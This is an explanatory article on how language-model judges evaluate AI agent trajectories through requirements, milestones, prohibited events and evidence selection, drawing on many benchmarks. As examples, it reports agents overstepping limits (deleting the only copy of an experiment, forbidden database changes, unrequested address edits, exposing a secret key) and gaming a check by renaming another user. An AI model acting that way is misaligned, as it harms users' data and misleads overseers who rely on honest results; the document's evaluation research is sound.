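# Judging AI agents' work by task requirements and milestones

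## Agent trajectories and two ways to divide the judging

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It may run commands in a terminal, click through web pages or call a company's booking system. After each action, it gets a result and chooses its next action. A trajectory is the full record of a run, with its messages, actions, tool outputs and screenshots in order. Researchers and developers judge trajectories to measure how good an agent is, to pick out runs worth training on, and to find out what went wrong. People cannot read them all, so language models now do much of the judging.

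A long trajectory usually has to be split up before a model can judge it well, and there are two main ways to split it. The first is by position, where the model reads the record in consecutive stretches and a program combines the results. The second is by task requirement, where someone lists the requirements and the model checks each one against the relevant parts of the record.

### What the record holds

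Most researchers measure a trajectory in steps. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) treats a step as a thought (the agent's written reasoning), an action, and an observation (what came back). For web agents, the observation alone can be large. In *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), it includes a screenshot of the browser, the page's element tree, and a text-based tree derived from the element tree.

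The final state, by contrast, is the files, records and settings as the agent left them. In an example from Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an agent may end its transcript by telling the user that a flight is booked, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A good final result can also hide a bad run. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. That directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment, but the benchmark scored the run as solved.

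In a more ordinary, invented run, an agent must refund customers whose March orders came late. It may spend at most €500 in total, must check eligibility before each refund, and must email a summary to finance. The run has 120 steps. The agent refunds €180 at step 22 and €190 at step 58. At step 77 it changes a customer's address, which nobody asked for. At step 88 it checks eligibility for the last refund, and at step 101 it refunds €170. It sends the summary and reports success.

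### What a judge does

A judge is a language model, with or without tools, that decides whether a trajectory meets a standard. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) writes the simple case as ŷ = J(x, C), where the model J takes the item being evaluated, x, and the context supplied by the evaluator, C (the task, a policy document, a list of criteria), and returns a verdict, ŷ. This judge has only the material it is given, whereas a judge with tools can also open a file, query a database or run the code again. Tools matter when the decisive fact is missing from the log, because no way of dividing the log can supply it.

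If someone has written down the correct final state for a task, a script can often do the judging instead by comparing that state with the actual one. But scripts tend to be strict. In one case from Lù and colleagues, an agent was asked which national park is closest to the largest city in Maine. It named Acadia in a full sentence and was marked wrong because the script accepted only the bare name. Across their test runs, the benchmarks' own rules counted as successful only 55.9% of the runs that experts considered successful. A company running an agent for real customers also usually has no answer key.

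A language-model judge used in place of a missing answer key can reach different verdicts than the key would, though. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, ran 2,160 simulated airline and retail service conversations and scored each one with both a judge that read the conversation and a check of the final database. The judge gave the same verdict on a second reading 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of the conversations.

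### Measuring a judge

Researchers test a judge by comparing its verdicts with labels they trust, usually from people. Suppose people have labelled 100 runs, and a judge has then evaluated the same 100.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 60 successful runs | 54 | 6 |
| 40 failed runs | 18 | 22 |

- **False acceptance:** the judge passes a failed run, or an unmet requirement, as good. Here that happens 18 times, in 45% of the failed runs.
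- **False rejection:** the judge marks a successful run, or a met requirement, as bad. Here that happens 6 times, in 10% of the successful runs.
- **Precision:** the share of accepted runs that really succeeded, here 54 of 72, or 75%.
- **Recall:** the share of successful runs that the judge accepted, here 54 of 60, or 90%.
- **Cohen's kappa:** agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Judge and people agree on 76% of the runs; a judge accepting 72% of runs at random would agree on 54.4%; so kappa is (0.76 − 0.544) / (1 − 0.544), or about 0.47.

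Precision and recall depend on which outcome counts as positive. Lù and colleagues treat success as the positive class, so their "false positive" is a failed run that the judge accepted. Rahman and colleagues treat the presence of an error as positive, so their false positive is an error-free run that the judge flagged. The judge in the table has a recall of 90% when success is the positive class, but 55% (22 of 40) when errors are.

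In practice, a judge can make far more errors of one kind than the other. Rahman and colleagues had six leading models judge 600 software-engineering runs, of which 306 had failed and 294 were correct. By their percentages, GPT-5.5 accepted 55 of the failed runs and rejected 161 of the correct ones, while Claude Opus 4.6 accepted 209 failed runs and rejected 50 correct ones. Which judge is better depends on which error does more harm. Someone collecting training examples will mind the false acceptances, while someone with few successful runs to spare may mind the rejections more.

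### Why length is a problem

The most obvious difficulty is that the record of an agent's run may not fit in a language model's context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once. Many current models have room for somewhat more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* (Raj, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 failed runs whose logs and related files had a median size of 286,000 tokens. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examined a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine-learning paper. The run generated about 13 million tokens. The lead agent made 554 tool calls and delegated work to sub-agents 79 times, and the sub-agents produced 89% of the text.

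The crude remedy for a long transcript is to cut it, and Im's judge received only the head and tail of any transcript longer than 12,000 characters. The cuts were not the main source of error in the cases that mattered most, 11 conversations in which the agent had made a database change that company policy forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of them whether it saw the shortened transcript or the full one.

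So a visible step can still go unnoticed, partly because trouble often starts long before the end. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LongRCA Bench*, had annotators review 1,140 failed runs, averaging 156 steps, and mark the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. Another 48 steps followed that error in the median run, and more than 100 did in 28.4% of runs. Failed runs also tend to contain other errors. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators marked every local error in 50 failed runs and found an average of 7.62 per run, only one of them critical. The last step rarely reveals the failure, either. It looked correct in 84.1% of the failed coding and computer-use runs that Rahman and colleagues studied.

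Judges are bad at finding the step where a run went wrong. The best of the six models that Rahman and colleagues tested identified the exact step of the first mistake in 26.8% of software-engineering runs and 32.3% of computer-use runs, and placement errors were largest on the longest runs. People also find this hard. When two annotators marked the same run for Zhang and colleagues, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time. A judge can often tell that a run failed without knowing where. Run length mattered less for this easier task, since the six models did much better on computer-use runs than on software-engineering runs of about the same length.

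Raj and colleagues think judges fail mostly because they search too little, settling early on a plausible explanation and leaving the rest of the log unread. They tested this by giving a judge with file-reading tools three more turns. On the 50 long runs, asking Claude Opus 4.8 only to reconsider barely raised its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.471 to 0.479. Telling it to look for evidence it had not yet examined raised the score to 0.608. On short logs, where the judge had already seen nearly everything, the extra turns often changed a right answer to a wrong one. This is fairly good evidence that on long logs, what the judge looks at matters as much as how well it reasons.

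### Four ways to read a run

An evaluator can give the judge the whole record at once. Nothing is lost, provided the record fits, and the judge can in principle connect any two steps. The objection is that the judge then has to find a needle in a haystack, as Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) put it in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* when discussing runs with many screenshots. But dividing the record does not always help. Zhang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Flash look for the decisive error in three ways. It found the exact step in 7.6% of runs when it read the whole log at once, 5.3% when it went through step by step, and 3.4% when it repeatedly halved the log. All three figures are poor, and they concern locating an error rather than passing or failing a run, but they do not support the idea that smaller pieces alone make the task easier.

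A judge that reads only the end of a run has much less to read, but this works only when the end contains what the judge needs. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk, took correct runs and inserted a single fault in each, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four of the six kinds of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and this reply flagged between 34% and 76% of those faults, depending on the kind, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often, so it had detected nothing. The same model, given every step and told to check each one, flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. Those runs were only about six steps long, so the experiment does not show how well a judge would handle hundreds of steps.

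The two remaining methods divide the work. In positional chunking, a program cuts the trajectory into windows, which are stretches of consecutive steps, and the judge reads each window separately. Inspect Scout, a tool for analysing agent transcripts, does this when a conversation is too long for the judge. According to Meridian Labs' documentation page *Multi Agent*, the program makes segments that fill at most 80% of the judge's available context, asks the same question about each, and merges the answers. For a yes-or-no question, the default rule is "any", which makes the merged answer yes if the answer for any segment is yes. This rule is sensible for asking whether the agent did anything harmful, since one instance is enough for a yes. It is less obviously right for a question whose answer depends on steps in different windows, because no single reading covers them all.

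The other method divides the judging by the task's requirements. A requirement is a single condition that the task places on the result or on how the agent reaches it, and that a judge can mark as met or unmet. It may concern the final state, the order of events, or something that must never happen. The written list of requirements is called a rubric. For each requirement, the judge gets an evidence set, which contains the steps, screenshots or files relevant to it. Rosset and colleagues built their Universal Verifier, a judge for agents that operate web pages, along these lines. One model call writes the rubric from the task alone, before any model is given the run. The system then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each requirement and passes on the few most relevant screenshots for each.

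In the refund task, the €500 limit would be one requirement, and its evidence set would be the steps at which the agent paid out money, however far apart they are. The judge could then add up the three amounts without keeping track of all 120 steps. But unlike reading everything, this method depends on the list including what matters and on the search finding the right steps.

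## Requirements, milestones and prohibited events

The €500 limit is one item on a list that has to cover the whole refund task. People who build tests for agents call such items requirements, subgoals, milestones, checkpoints or key nodes, often without distinguishing between them. The differences matter because they determine what should happen when a run misses an item.

A requirement is a condition set by the person who assigned the work or by a policy that governs it, so a run that misses one has fallen short. A milestone is only an intermediate state that someone expects a run to reach on the way to success, such as having the list of late orders on the screen. Nobody wants that state for its own sake, so an agent that finds the late orders another way has done nothing wrong. A prohibited event must not happen at any point in the run, even if the agent puts it right afterwards.

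A checkpoint is a milestone or requirement with a defined test and usually a share of the score. The test may cover less than the requirement. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) has an example from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work. One task required judgements about whether a budget was sufficient, but the scoring program checked only the totals. Replies that reversed the judgements or left them out got full marks.

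### Six logical forms

Requirements also apply to different parts of the run. The table breaks the refund task into six requirements, one for each logical form. T is the last step of the run.

| Form | Met when | In the refund task | In the 120-step run |
|---|---|---|---|
| True at the end | the condition holds after step T | Every customer with a late March order has a refund | Met, if these three customers are the only ones |
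| Reached at some point | the condition holds after at least one step | Finance gets a summary by email | Met |
| Never | the event occurs at no step | The agent changes nothing in a customer's record except to pay a refund | Unmet at step 77 |
| Before or after | each event B has a matching event A earlier in the run | An eligibility check comes before each refund | Met for the €170 refund (steps 88 and 101); the judge must still look for the other two checks |
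| In total | the sum over all steps stays within the limit | Refunds add up to at most €500 | Unmet: 180 + 190 + 170 = €540 |
| Only if a condition holds | whenever P is true, Q is true | A customer who fails the check gets no refund | Does not apply if everyone passed |

These forms require different amounts of evidence. A judge can confirm the summary requirement from one email, and one address change is enough to show that the ban on changes was broken. But it must check every step to confirm that a ban held, and find every amount to confirm a total. If it overlooks the refund at step 101, it gets €370 and passes the run. For an ordering requirement, it must find two steps and a link between them, since a check on one customer does not cover a refund to another. A judge with access to the payment records may be able to confirm the total from the final state alone, but those records will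 not show whether the checks came first.

A conditional requirement needs a third verdict, "does not apply", for cases where the condition never arises. If the judge counts the requirement as met in those cases, the agent gets credit for a situation it never faced. Fixed tests work poorly when the condition depends on the outside world. *WebCanvas* (Pan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of booking a flight to Hawaii next month if the weather is favourable. The right final state depends on the forecast, so nobody can write it down in advance.

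Writing the list can also expose a problem in the task. If these three customers are the only ones who qualify, no agent can refund them all and stay under €500. The agent should stop at €370 and ask. But if the score is the number of requirements met, that agent scores no higher than one that overspends, because stopping leaves a customer without a refund and paying breaks the limit.

*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses two rules to combine the verdicts into a result for the whole run. Each criterion cⱼ is 1 if the run meets it and 0 if not, and has a weight wⱼ. The score is ρ = Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ, but the run succeeds only if it meets every criterion. If the refund run did contain all its eligibility checks, it meets three of the five requirements that apply, so with equal weights it scores 0.6 and fails.

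### ToolSandbox: a graph of milestones

Lu, Holleis and colleagues (2024), in *TOOLSANDBOX*, worked out a scoring method that handles several of these forms at once. Their benchmark, from Apple, gives an agent 34 tools for things like contacts, messages, reminders and device settings, and has 1,032 test scenarios. In one of them, a user wants to send a text message while cellular service is off. The scenario has four milestones:

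1. The settings database shows cellular service switched on.
2. The agent calls the contact-search tool with the right arguments, before or after milestone 1.
3. The agent calls the send-message tool with the right arguments, after milestones 1 and 2.
4. The message database contains a message with exactly the right phone number and roughly the expected text, after milestone 3.

The milestones form a directed acyclic graph. Arrows run from milestones 1 and 2 to milestone 3, and from milestone 3 to milestone 4. Following the arrows never leads back to an earlier milestone. No arrow joins milestones 1 and 2, so the agent may reach them in either order.

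The benchmark stores a snapshot of the databases and the conversation at every turn. After the run, a program compares each milestone with each snapshot and gives the pair a similarity between 0 and 1. It checks cellular service for an exact match and scores the text of a message by shared wording. When a milestone covers several fields, the program takes the geometric mean of their similarities, so a 0 for any field makes the result for the whole milestone 0.

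The program then looks for the best way to assign milestones to turns. It discards any assignment that breaks the order in the graph and keeps the one with the highest average similarity:

score₊ = max over f of (1/m) Σᵢ sim(vᵢ, s_f(i))

Here m is the number of milestones, vᵢ is one milestone, and s_f(i) is the snapshot that the assignment f pairs with it. Prohibited events, which Lu and colleagues call minefields, go through the same matching to produce score₋. The final score is:

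score = score₊ × 1[score₋ = 0]

The last factor is 1 if no minefield matches and 0 otherwise, so a single match makes the whole score 0, whatever else the agent achieved. Because any similarity above zero counts as a match, a loosely defined minefield can give a score of 0 to an agent that did nothing prohibited.

Suppose an agent finds the contact, tries to send the text, gets a connection error, switches on cellular service and sends the text again. The first three milestones match fully. In the fourth, the phone number scores 1 and the wording 0.64, so the milestone scores √(1 × 0.64) = 0.8. The average is (1 + 1 + 1 + 0.8) / 4 = 0.95. The failed attempt doesn't lower the score, because the best assignment uses the later call. If the agent had texted the wrong number instead, milestones 3 and 4 would both score 0 and the run would get 0.5, unless the scenario defined texting the wrong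 number as a minefield.

Lu and colleagues use minefields mainly for tasks that the agent cannot complete with its tools. In one scenario, the agent has no way to learn the current time, so it should never call the tool that calculates a time difference. GPT-4 made up a timestamp, called the tool and scored 0.

The results on these impossible tasks show the weakness of using only prohibitions, which an agent can satisfy by doing nothing. GPT-4o had the best average score in the benchmark, 73.0 out of 100, but got only 42.0 on these tasks. Mistral-7B averaged only 29.8 but got 76.8 on them. Lu and colleagues regard this high score as a side effect, because Mistral-7B often failed to recognise when a tool call was needed, and an agent that calls no tools triggers no minefields.

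The method can also express narrower bans. One test checks that nothing in a particular database changed between two milestones. In the refund task, that could mean no changes to customer records between the first refund and the summary. Another test checks that the agent used the output of one tool call in a later call, which would catch a phone number that the agent had invented. Writing milestones takes knowledge and repeated revision, which Lu and colleagues name as an obstacle to adding more scenarios. Two in-house experts created and checked the existing ones.

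### Checkpoints, key nodes and what came after

*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) uses a simpler structure. It simulates a software company and gives each of its 175 tasks a list of checkpoints worth points. A checkpoint may cover the accuracy of some data, an exchange with a simulated colleague, or an action such as copying a code repository. Short Python functions test most checkpoints by inspecting files, the company's internal websites or the agent's trajectory, and a language model judges less structured work.

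Their full score is 1 if the run passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Their partial score adds a bonus for finishing:

S_partial = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × S_full

A run with three of four points gets 0.375, and a run with all four gets 1, so the last point is worth more than the other three together. Xu and colleagues designed the score this way to give credit for progress while strongly favouring complete work. Their best agent, running on Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 30.3% of the tasks and averaged 39.3% on the partial score.

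An evaluator usually cannot inspect a live website's database, so the final state is harder to check. Pan and colleagues instead check key nodes, which they define as steps the task requires whatever route the agent takes. For finding top-rated upcoming adventure films on Rotten Tomatoes, the key nodes are opening the page of upcoming films, filtering by genre and sorting. An agent may reach the page through a search engine or the home page, and may filter before or after sorting. Where possible, the test checks the web address, which is less likely to change than a button's position in the page.

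Pan and colleagues' dataset has 542 tasks and 2,439 key nodes, and a run succeeds only if it reaches every node for its task. The best agent reached 48.8% of the nodes in the test set but completed only 23.1% of the tasks. Reaching the last node would have been enough to prove success in only 46 of the 104 test tasks, which is a good reason to check earlier steps on sites where the evaluator cannot see the underlying data. But the nodes were hard to define. The researchers discarded 142 of 780 candidate tasks because the task was ambiguous or they could not clearly say what its key nodes were.

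Several later benchmarks kept the fine-grained scoring but dropped the prescribed route. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) gave up key nodes because these depend on annotation quality and break when websites change. Of 650 tasks they sampled from the older collection that WebCanvas had also drawn on, 47% were invalid or had outdated reference routes. Their judge first has a model write "key points" from the task description, such as the location and rating for a restaurant search. These points are requirements, so redesigning the website does not make them obsolete.

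*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of 108 long desktop tasks from XLANG Lab, averages 27.25 checkpoints per task. Its evaluators test all of them against the final state and impose no order, so different routes can earn full credit. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025), which takes its scoring structure from TheAgentCompany, also tests its checkpoints after the run and imposes no order. *The Agent's First Day* (2026), another workplace benchmark, scores agents by the share of checkpoints they complete, with no completion bonus.

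Recent benchmarks still use the all-or-nothing rule alongside partial credit. Among those whose grading rules *AgentTime* (2026) compares, AppWorld, OSWorld 2.0, Agents' Last Exam and TUA-Bench all count a task as a success only if the agent earns full marks. The choice of score can change which agent ranks higher. On OSWorld 2.0, when both agents could take several actions at a time, GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but completed fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

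Even partial credit can mean different things. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for web research, splits each checkpoint into smaller tests and reports four scores. Take an invented task with two checkpoints, one made up of two tests and the other of eight. An agent passes both tests in the small checkpoint and six of the eight in the large one. Its scores are:

- 0 for complete success
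- 0.5 for the share of checkpoints passed in full
- 0.875 for the average share passed within each checkpoint, (1 + 0.75) / 2
- 0.8 for the share of all tests passed, 8 / 10

A reader who sees only "partial score" cannot tell which of these it is, or how much of the result comes from how the author grouped the tests.

### Milestones from a reference solution

Some tasks already have a correct solution, from which a program can derive the milestones. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (Shu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) does this with Traceprobe, a tool for analysing the trajectories of coding agents. Five combinations of model and agent software each attempted the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, for a total of 2,500 runs. Each task comes with a patch that fixes the issue. Traceprobe treats the files changed by that patch as the relevant ones and finds the first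 step at which a run reaches each of five milestones.

| Event | Share of runs, lowest to highest of the five combinations |
|---|---|
| M1: reads a relevant file | 97.8–99.8% |
| M2: writes to a relevant file | 91.8–95.8% |
| M3: has written to all relevant files | 82.2–86.2% |
| M4: runs a validation command that passes | 1.4–4.4% |
| M5: takes a "justified" action, such as reading a relevant file or running a validation command | 99.8–100% |
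| Resolves the issue | 64.2–78.4% |

The tool found one sensible-sounding milestone, running a passing test, in fewer than one run in twenty, although most runs resolved the issue. A rule that required all five milestones would reject nearly every correct run. Milestones that almost every run reaches are also of little use for telling runs apart, and agents typically reach M1 and M5 by the second step.

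M3 looks more informative, but in all five combinations more runs reached it than resolved the issue, so some agents edited every file in the reference patch and still got the fix wrong. Shu and colleagues use the milestones to measure when an agent makes progress, and say that the milestones do not measure whether the patch is correct. The milestones can show, for instance, that one agent finds the right code early in a long run and then spends many steps on the rest.

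A reference patch is also only one solution. Shu and colleagues label successful reads and searches outside the patch's files "off-anchor". These made up 10.2% to 23.0% of the actions in a typical run, depending on the combination. A programmer often has to read other files to understand a bug, and the patch does not record what its author read, so off-anchor actions are not necessarily wasted effort, though some may be.

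### When a necessary milestone is not necessary

A milestone is necessary only if every possible successful run reaches it, but the person who labels it necessary has usually seen only a few such runs. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may have missed valid routes, and that their key nodes may therefore penalise correct work.

ToolSandbox's graph solves only part of this problem, because it lets the agent reach some milestones in a different order but still counts every milestone. It can't express alternatives such as "search the contacts or find the number in an old message". An agent that took the number from an old message could send the text correctly and still score 0.75 because it missed milestone 2.

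Requiring each action to match a recorded route is stricter still. Pan and colleagues compared this kind of scoring with scoring by key nodes on 40 tasks. MindAct, a model trained on recorded routes, predicted 44.3% of the recorded steps correctly, while GPT-3.5 predicted 15.5%. On the live websites, however, MindAct reached 25.5% of the key nodes and GPT-3.5 reached 35.4%. Changes to the websites explain some of this reversal, so the comparison does not show how much of it is due to alternative routes. It does show that skill at reproducing a recorded route may not carry over to doing the task.

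One fix is to give the agent credit for a missing milestone when the result is good. In the wealth-management benchmark, an agent that produces a correct final spreadsheet also gets the points for reading the input files, even if its trajectory lacks the keyword the test checks for. This is reasonable for a milestone, whose purpose is to help produce the result. It would be a mistake for the eligibility checks in the refund task, because the company requires them even when every refund is correct.

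A run may also reach a milestone and then undo it. Sometimes the task requires this. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) describes a shopping task in which the agent must add a phone and a set of pots to the cart and then remove the phone. The correct final cart contains only the pots, as it would if the agent had never added the phone. More often, undoing a milestone is a mistake. WebCanvas awards the point when the agent reaches the milestone, so an agent that sets the genre filter and later clears it by accident keeps the point. Whoever writes the milestones has to specify whether each condition must hold at some point during the run or still hold at the end.

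A prohibited event still counts if the agent later undoes it. If the refund agent had changed the customer's address back at step 90, the final record would look correct, but a parcel could have gone to the wrong address in the meantime.

Luck is harder to deal with. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) studied τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. The simulated customer sometimes confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no chance to carry out the action. Some of these runs still passed by accident.

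An agent can also pass a test without doing the task as asked. Xu and colleagues saw an agent that could not find the person it was supposed to contact, so it changed another user's name to that person's. A test that checked only for a message to someone with that name would accept this. OSWorld 2.0 describes a similar problem in a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a test that checks only the points along the way will accept a driving route. Test designers can prevent these errors by also requiring that the agent leave user names unchanged or that the travel mode be walking, but they have to think of these requirements first.

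The last difficulty is that requirements depend on each other. Hu and colleagues studied 619 failed runs by six computer-use agents and found that errors spread for a median of 17 steps before they became visible, and 60% surfaced only at the final step. In one run, an agent auditing subscriptions skipped seven real payment records and invented charges at step 14. It then put the false figures into a saved memo and, 50 steps after the original mistake, into a draft post.

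Suppose the list for this task has three requirements: correct charges, a correct memo and a correct post. If the judge compares each with the true records, one mistake in the charges makes the agent fail all three. That is fair to a user who needed a correct memo, but it is misleading as a diagnosis. The agent may have written the memo perfectly from the figures it had, and the penalty grows with the number of later items that whoever wrote the list happened to include. If the judge instead compares the memo with the agent's own figures, the memo passes, and the agent earns credit for a document full of invented charges.

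A better way is to record the dependency, as DevAI, a benchmark of AI-development tasks, does by listing prerequisites. The judge can then mark the memo as unmet and trace the cause to the charges. OSWorld 2.0 makes a related distinction in its analysis of why agents fail. It labels a challenge "blocked" if the agent reached it and failed because of it, and "untested" if, for example, the agent never got that far. An untested item still leaves the task unfinished, but it isn't evidence that the agent lacks the skill.

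### Whether to score the route

Benchmarks still differ in how much of the agent's process they examine. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), Agents' Last Exam compares the agent's output files with hidden references, while WeaveBench's judge also inspects logs, screenshots and the agent's actions.

The case for looking at the route rests on runs that end well and break rules on the way. Cao and colleagues had GPT-5 check six conditions in τ-bench runs: whether the agent's actions followed the company's policy, whether it described the policy correctly, whether it had done what it claimed, whether it reported data accurately, whether it respected the customer's wishes, and whether it answered their questions. They then calculated a stricter result:

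U′ = U × I₁ × I₂ × I₃ × I₄ × I₅ × I₆

U is 1 if the benchmark counted the run as a success, and each I is 1 if the run met that condition. A run passes the stricter test only if all these values are 1. Between 27% and 78% of the benchmark's successes failed this test, depending on the model and the type of task. In the retail tasks, GPT-5's success rate fell from 0.79 to 0.58. Mistral-Large-3 fell from 0.68 to 0.16 and dropped behind Kimi-K2-Thinking, which fell from 0.61 to 0.27. The researchers read all 131 airline runs that had passed the benchmark but failed the stricter test, and confirmed about 94% to 95% of the violations for each model. This is strong evidence that most of the flagged violations were real, but it does not show how many the judge missed.

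An agent can also cause harm outside the result the user asked for. In OSWorld 2.0, an agent could successfully upload a code repository but expose a secret access key in the process. Another agent with 398 MB of disk space left downloaded 372 MB of audio, which filled the disk. The benchmark covers such side effects in separate safety reports.

One objection to requirements and milestones is that they can omit valid routes their writers did not foresee. Cao and colleagues found τ-bench tasks with this problem. In some, the agent got contradictory marks for the same behaviour because a written criterion accepted the alternative while the database check penalised it. Milestones also need upkeep. Pan and colleagues had to remove or re-annotate 18 of their tasks in three months because websites had changed. Finally, most tasks outside benchmarks have no milestones. *Grounded Checklist Partial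 Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) points out that earlier schemes generally relied on milestones created together with the benchmark.

Most of these objections apply to milestones, whereas Cao and colleagues' evidence is about requirements. The company in the refund task asked for eligibility checks, so a judge that ignores them ignores part of the job, but the company did not ask the agent to open a particular page. A sound default is to let requirements and prohibited events decide whether a run passes, and to use milestones to measure progress and locate failures. Efficiency can be measured separately, as in ToolSandbox, which counts turns. The main exception is a task whose result the judge cannot inspect, as on many live websites. A milestone may then be the best available evidence that the agent did the work, although the evaluator has to accept that some successful runs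 will be failed for taking an unusual route.

This leaves open how serious a violation must be to disqualify a run. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examined runs with perfect scores on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and found many breaches of the agents' instructions. In 128 of 140 runs, Claude wrote to the customer and called a tool in the same message, which the rules forbade. In other cases an agent added two prices itself when it should have used the calculator tool, though one such sum, $248 + $259 = $507, was correct. Few customers would care about either breach, but they would care about an unauthorised refund. Cao and colleagues' formula treats every violation as equally disqualifying, though they suggest weighting violations by risk. Someone would then have to set the weights, and a high enough score elsewhere could again offset a serious breach.

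## Finding the evidence for each requirement

A judge with a list of requirements still has to find the steps that bear on each one.

### What the two kinds of judge compute

A judge that reads by position receives the task and a stretch of consecutive steps, from a to b:

v(a, b) = J(task, steps a to b)

A program then merges the verdicts for all the windows. A judge that works by requirement receives one requirement, rᵢ, and its evidence set, Eᵢ:

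vᵢ = J(rᵢ, Eᵢ), with Eᵢ = select(rᵢ, run)

Here "select" stands for whatever procedure picks the evidence. A final rule combines v₁ to vₙ into a result for the run.

When a judge reads the log in windows, the window boundaries determine what it sees before any requirement is considered. Judging by requirement means choosing evidence for each requirement, which can include a file or database record that never appeared in the log. But a requirement judge never sees a step that isn't selected for any requirement, whereas the windows together cover every step.

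Suppose a program splits the refund run into three windows of 40 steps, and the payments of €180, €190 and €170 fall in different windows. Asked whether refunds went over €500, the judge correctly answers no for each window, so the merged answer is also no. A requirement judge that is given steps 22, 58 and 101 together adds up the payments and gets €540. The window method could work if the program collected the amounts from each window instead of yes-or-no answers, but someone would first have to realise that this requirement needs a sum.

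### How much evidence is enough

A judge can confirm some requirements from a single step but needs every relevant step to confirm others. Suppose the selection finds each relevant step with probability p, independently of the others. If any one of k steps would prove the requirement met, the judge gets proof with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If the judge needs all of m steps, the probability is pᵐ.

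At p = 0.9, a judge looking for the summary email has a 90% chance of seeing it, or 99% if the email also appears later in a sent-mail folder. The judge has a 73% chance of seeing all three refunds, and would have a 35% chance if there were ten. In practice, misses tend to be correlated, since a search that overlooks one oddly worded refund will probably overlook the next one like it. This makes the difference between the two kinds of requirement smaller but doesn't eliminate it.

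When a requirement sets a limit or a ban, the judge can stop searching as soon as it finds a violation. If it finds nothing, either there were no violations or the search missed them, and the evidence set looks the same in both cases.

So the same lapse, one missed step, produces different errors:

| Form | Step that the selection misses | Resulting error |
|---|---|---|
| Reached at some point | The only step that proves it | False rejection |
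| Never | The violation | False acceptance |
| In total, with an upper limit | One of the payments | False acceptance |
| Before or after | The earlier event, such as the eligibility check | False rejection |
| Before or after | The later event, such as an unchecked refund | False acceptance |
| Only if a condition holds | The step at which the condition arises | False acceptance, because the judge marks the item "does not apply" |
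| True at the end | The last change to the condition | Either, depending on whether that change met or broke it |

Tuning a judge to treat missing evidence as failure makes it strict about the summary email, but doesn't help it catch a refund or an address change that is missing from the selected evidence.

### Starting from the files

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which judged software projects. It also introduces DevAI, the benchmark that lists prerequisites for its requirements. DevAI's 55 tasks ask an agent to build small machine-learning applications, and have 365 requirements and 125 optional preferences in total. One task, to create images with hidden text, requires a working script at a given path, images of the right resolution in a results folder, and control images that contain the word "FUTURE".

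Three agents attempted the tasks, all running on GPT-4o with 30 minutes per task. Three experts then spent 58 hours judging which requirements the agents had met and another 28.5 person-hours settling their disagreements. By their consensus, GPT-Pilot met 44.8% of the requirements and OpenHands met 42.9%. If a requirement counts only when the agent has also met its prerequisites, the figures drop to 29.0% and 28.7%. Each of these two agents fully completed one task.

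The automated judge deals with each requirement as follows:

1. A program maps the project's files and the connections between them.
2. A model picks up to five files that the requirement refers to.
3. A reading tool opens them, whether they contain code, images or documents.
4. If the agent's trajectory is available, a model extracts the latest steps that ran, loaded or saved those files, with any error messages.
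5. A model receives the requirement and the collected evidence, and answers "satisfied" or "unsatisfied".

The researchers compared its verdicts with the experts' consensus, and did the same for a plain language-model judge that had no tools for gathering evidence. The figures below are for judging without the trajectory.

| Agent being judged | Plain judge | Judge that gathers evidence | One expert alone, on average |
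|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 84.2% | 88.5% | 89.3% |
| GPT-Pilot | 65.3% | 83.9% | 84.9% |
| OpenHands | 60.4% | 90.4% | 85.7% |

The plain judge did worse than these percentages suggest. A judge that marked every requirement unmet would have agreed with the experts on 57.1% of the OpenHands verdicts, and the plain judge did barely better. It found only 11.5% of the requirements met, while the experts found 42.9%. These figures imply that about nine in ten of its errors were false rejections, as one would expect when a judge does not see the proof that something exists. The comparison with single experts, if anything, favors the experts, because they helped form the consensus.

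Zhuge and colleagues also tested the judge on the OpenHands projects, adding its modules one at a time. A model that only answered the question agreed with the consensus on 65.0% of requirements. Adding the map of the project raised this to 76.0%, reading files raised it to 82.2%, and picking out the relevant files raised it to 90.4%.

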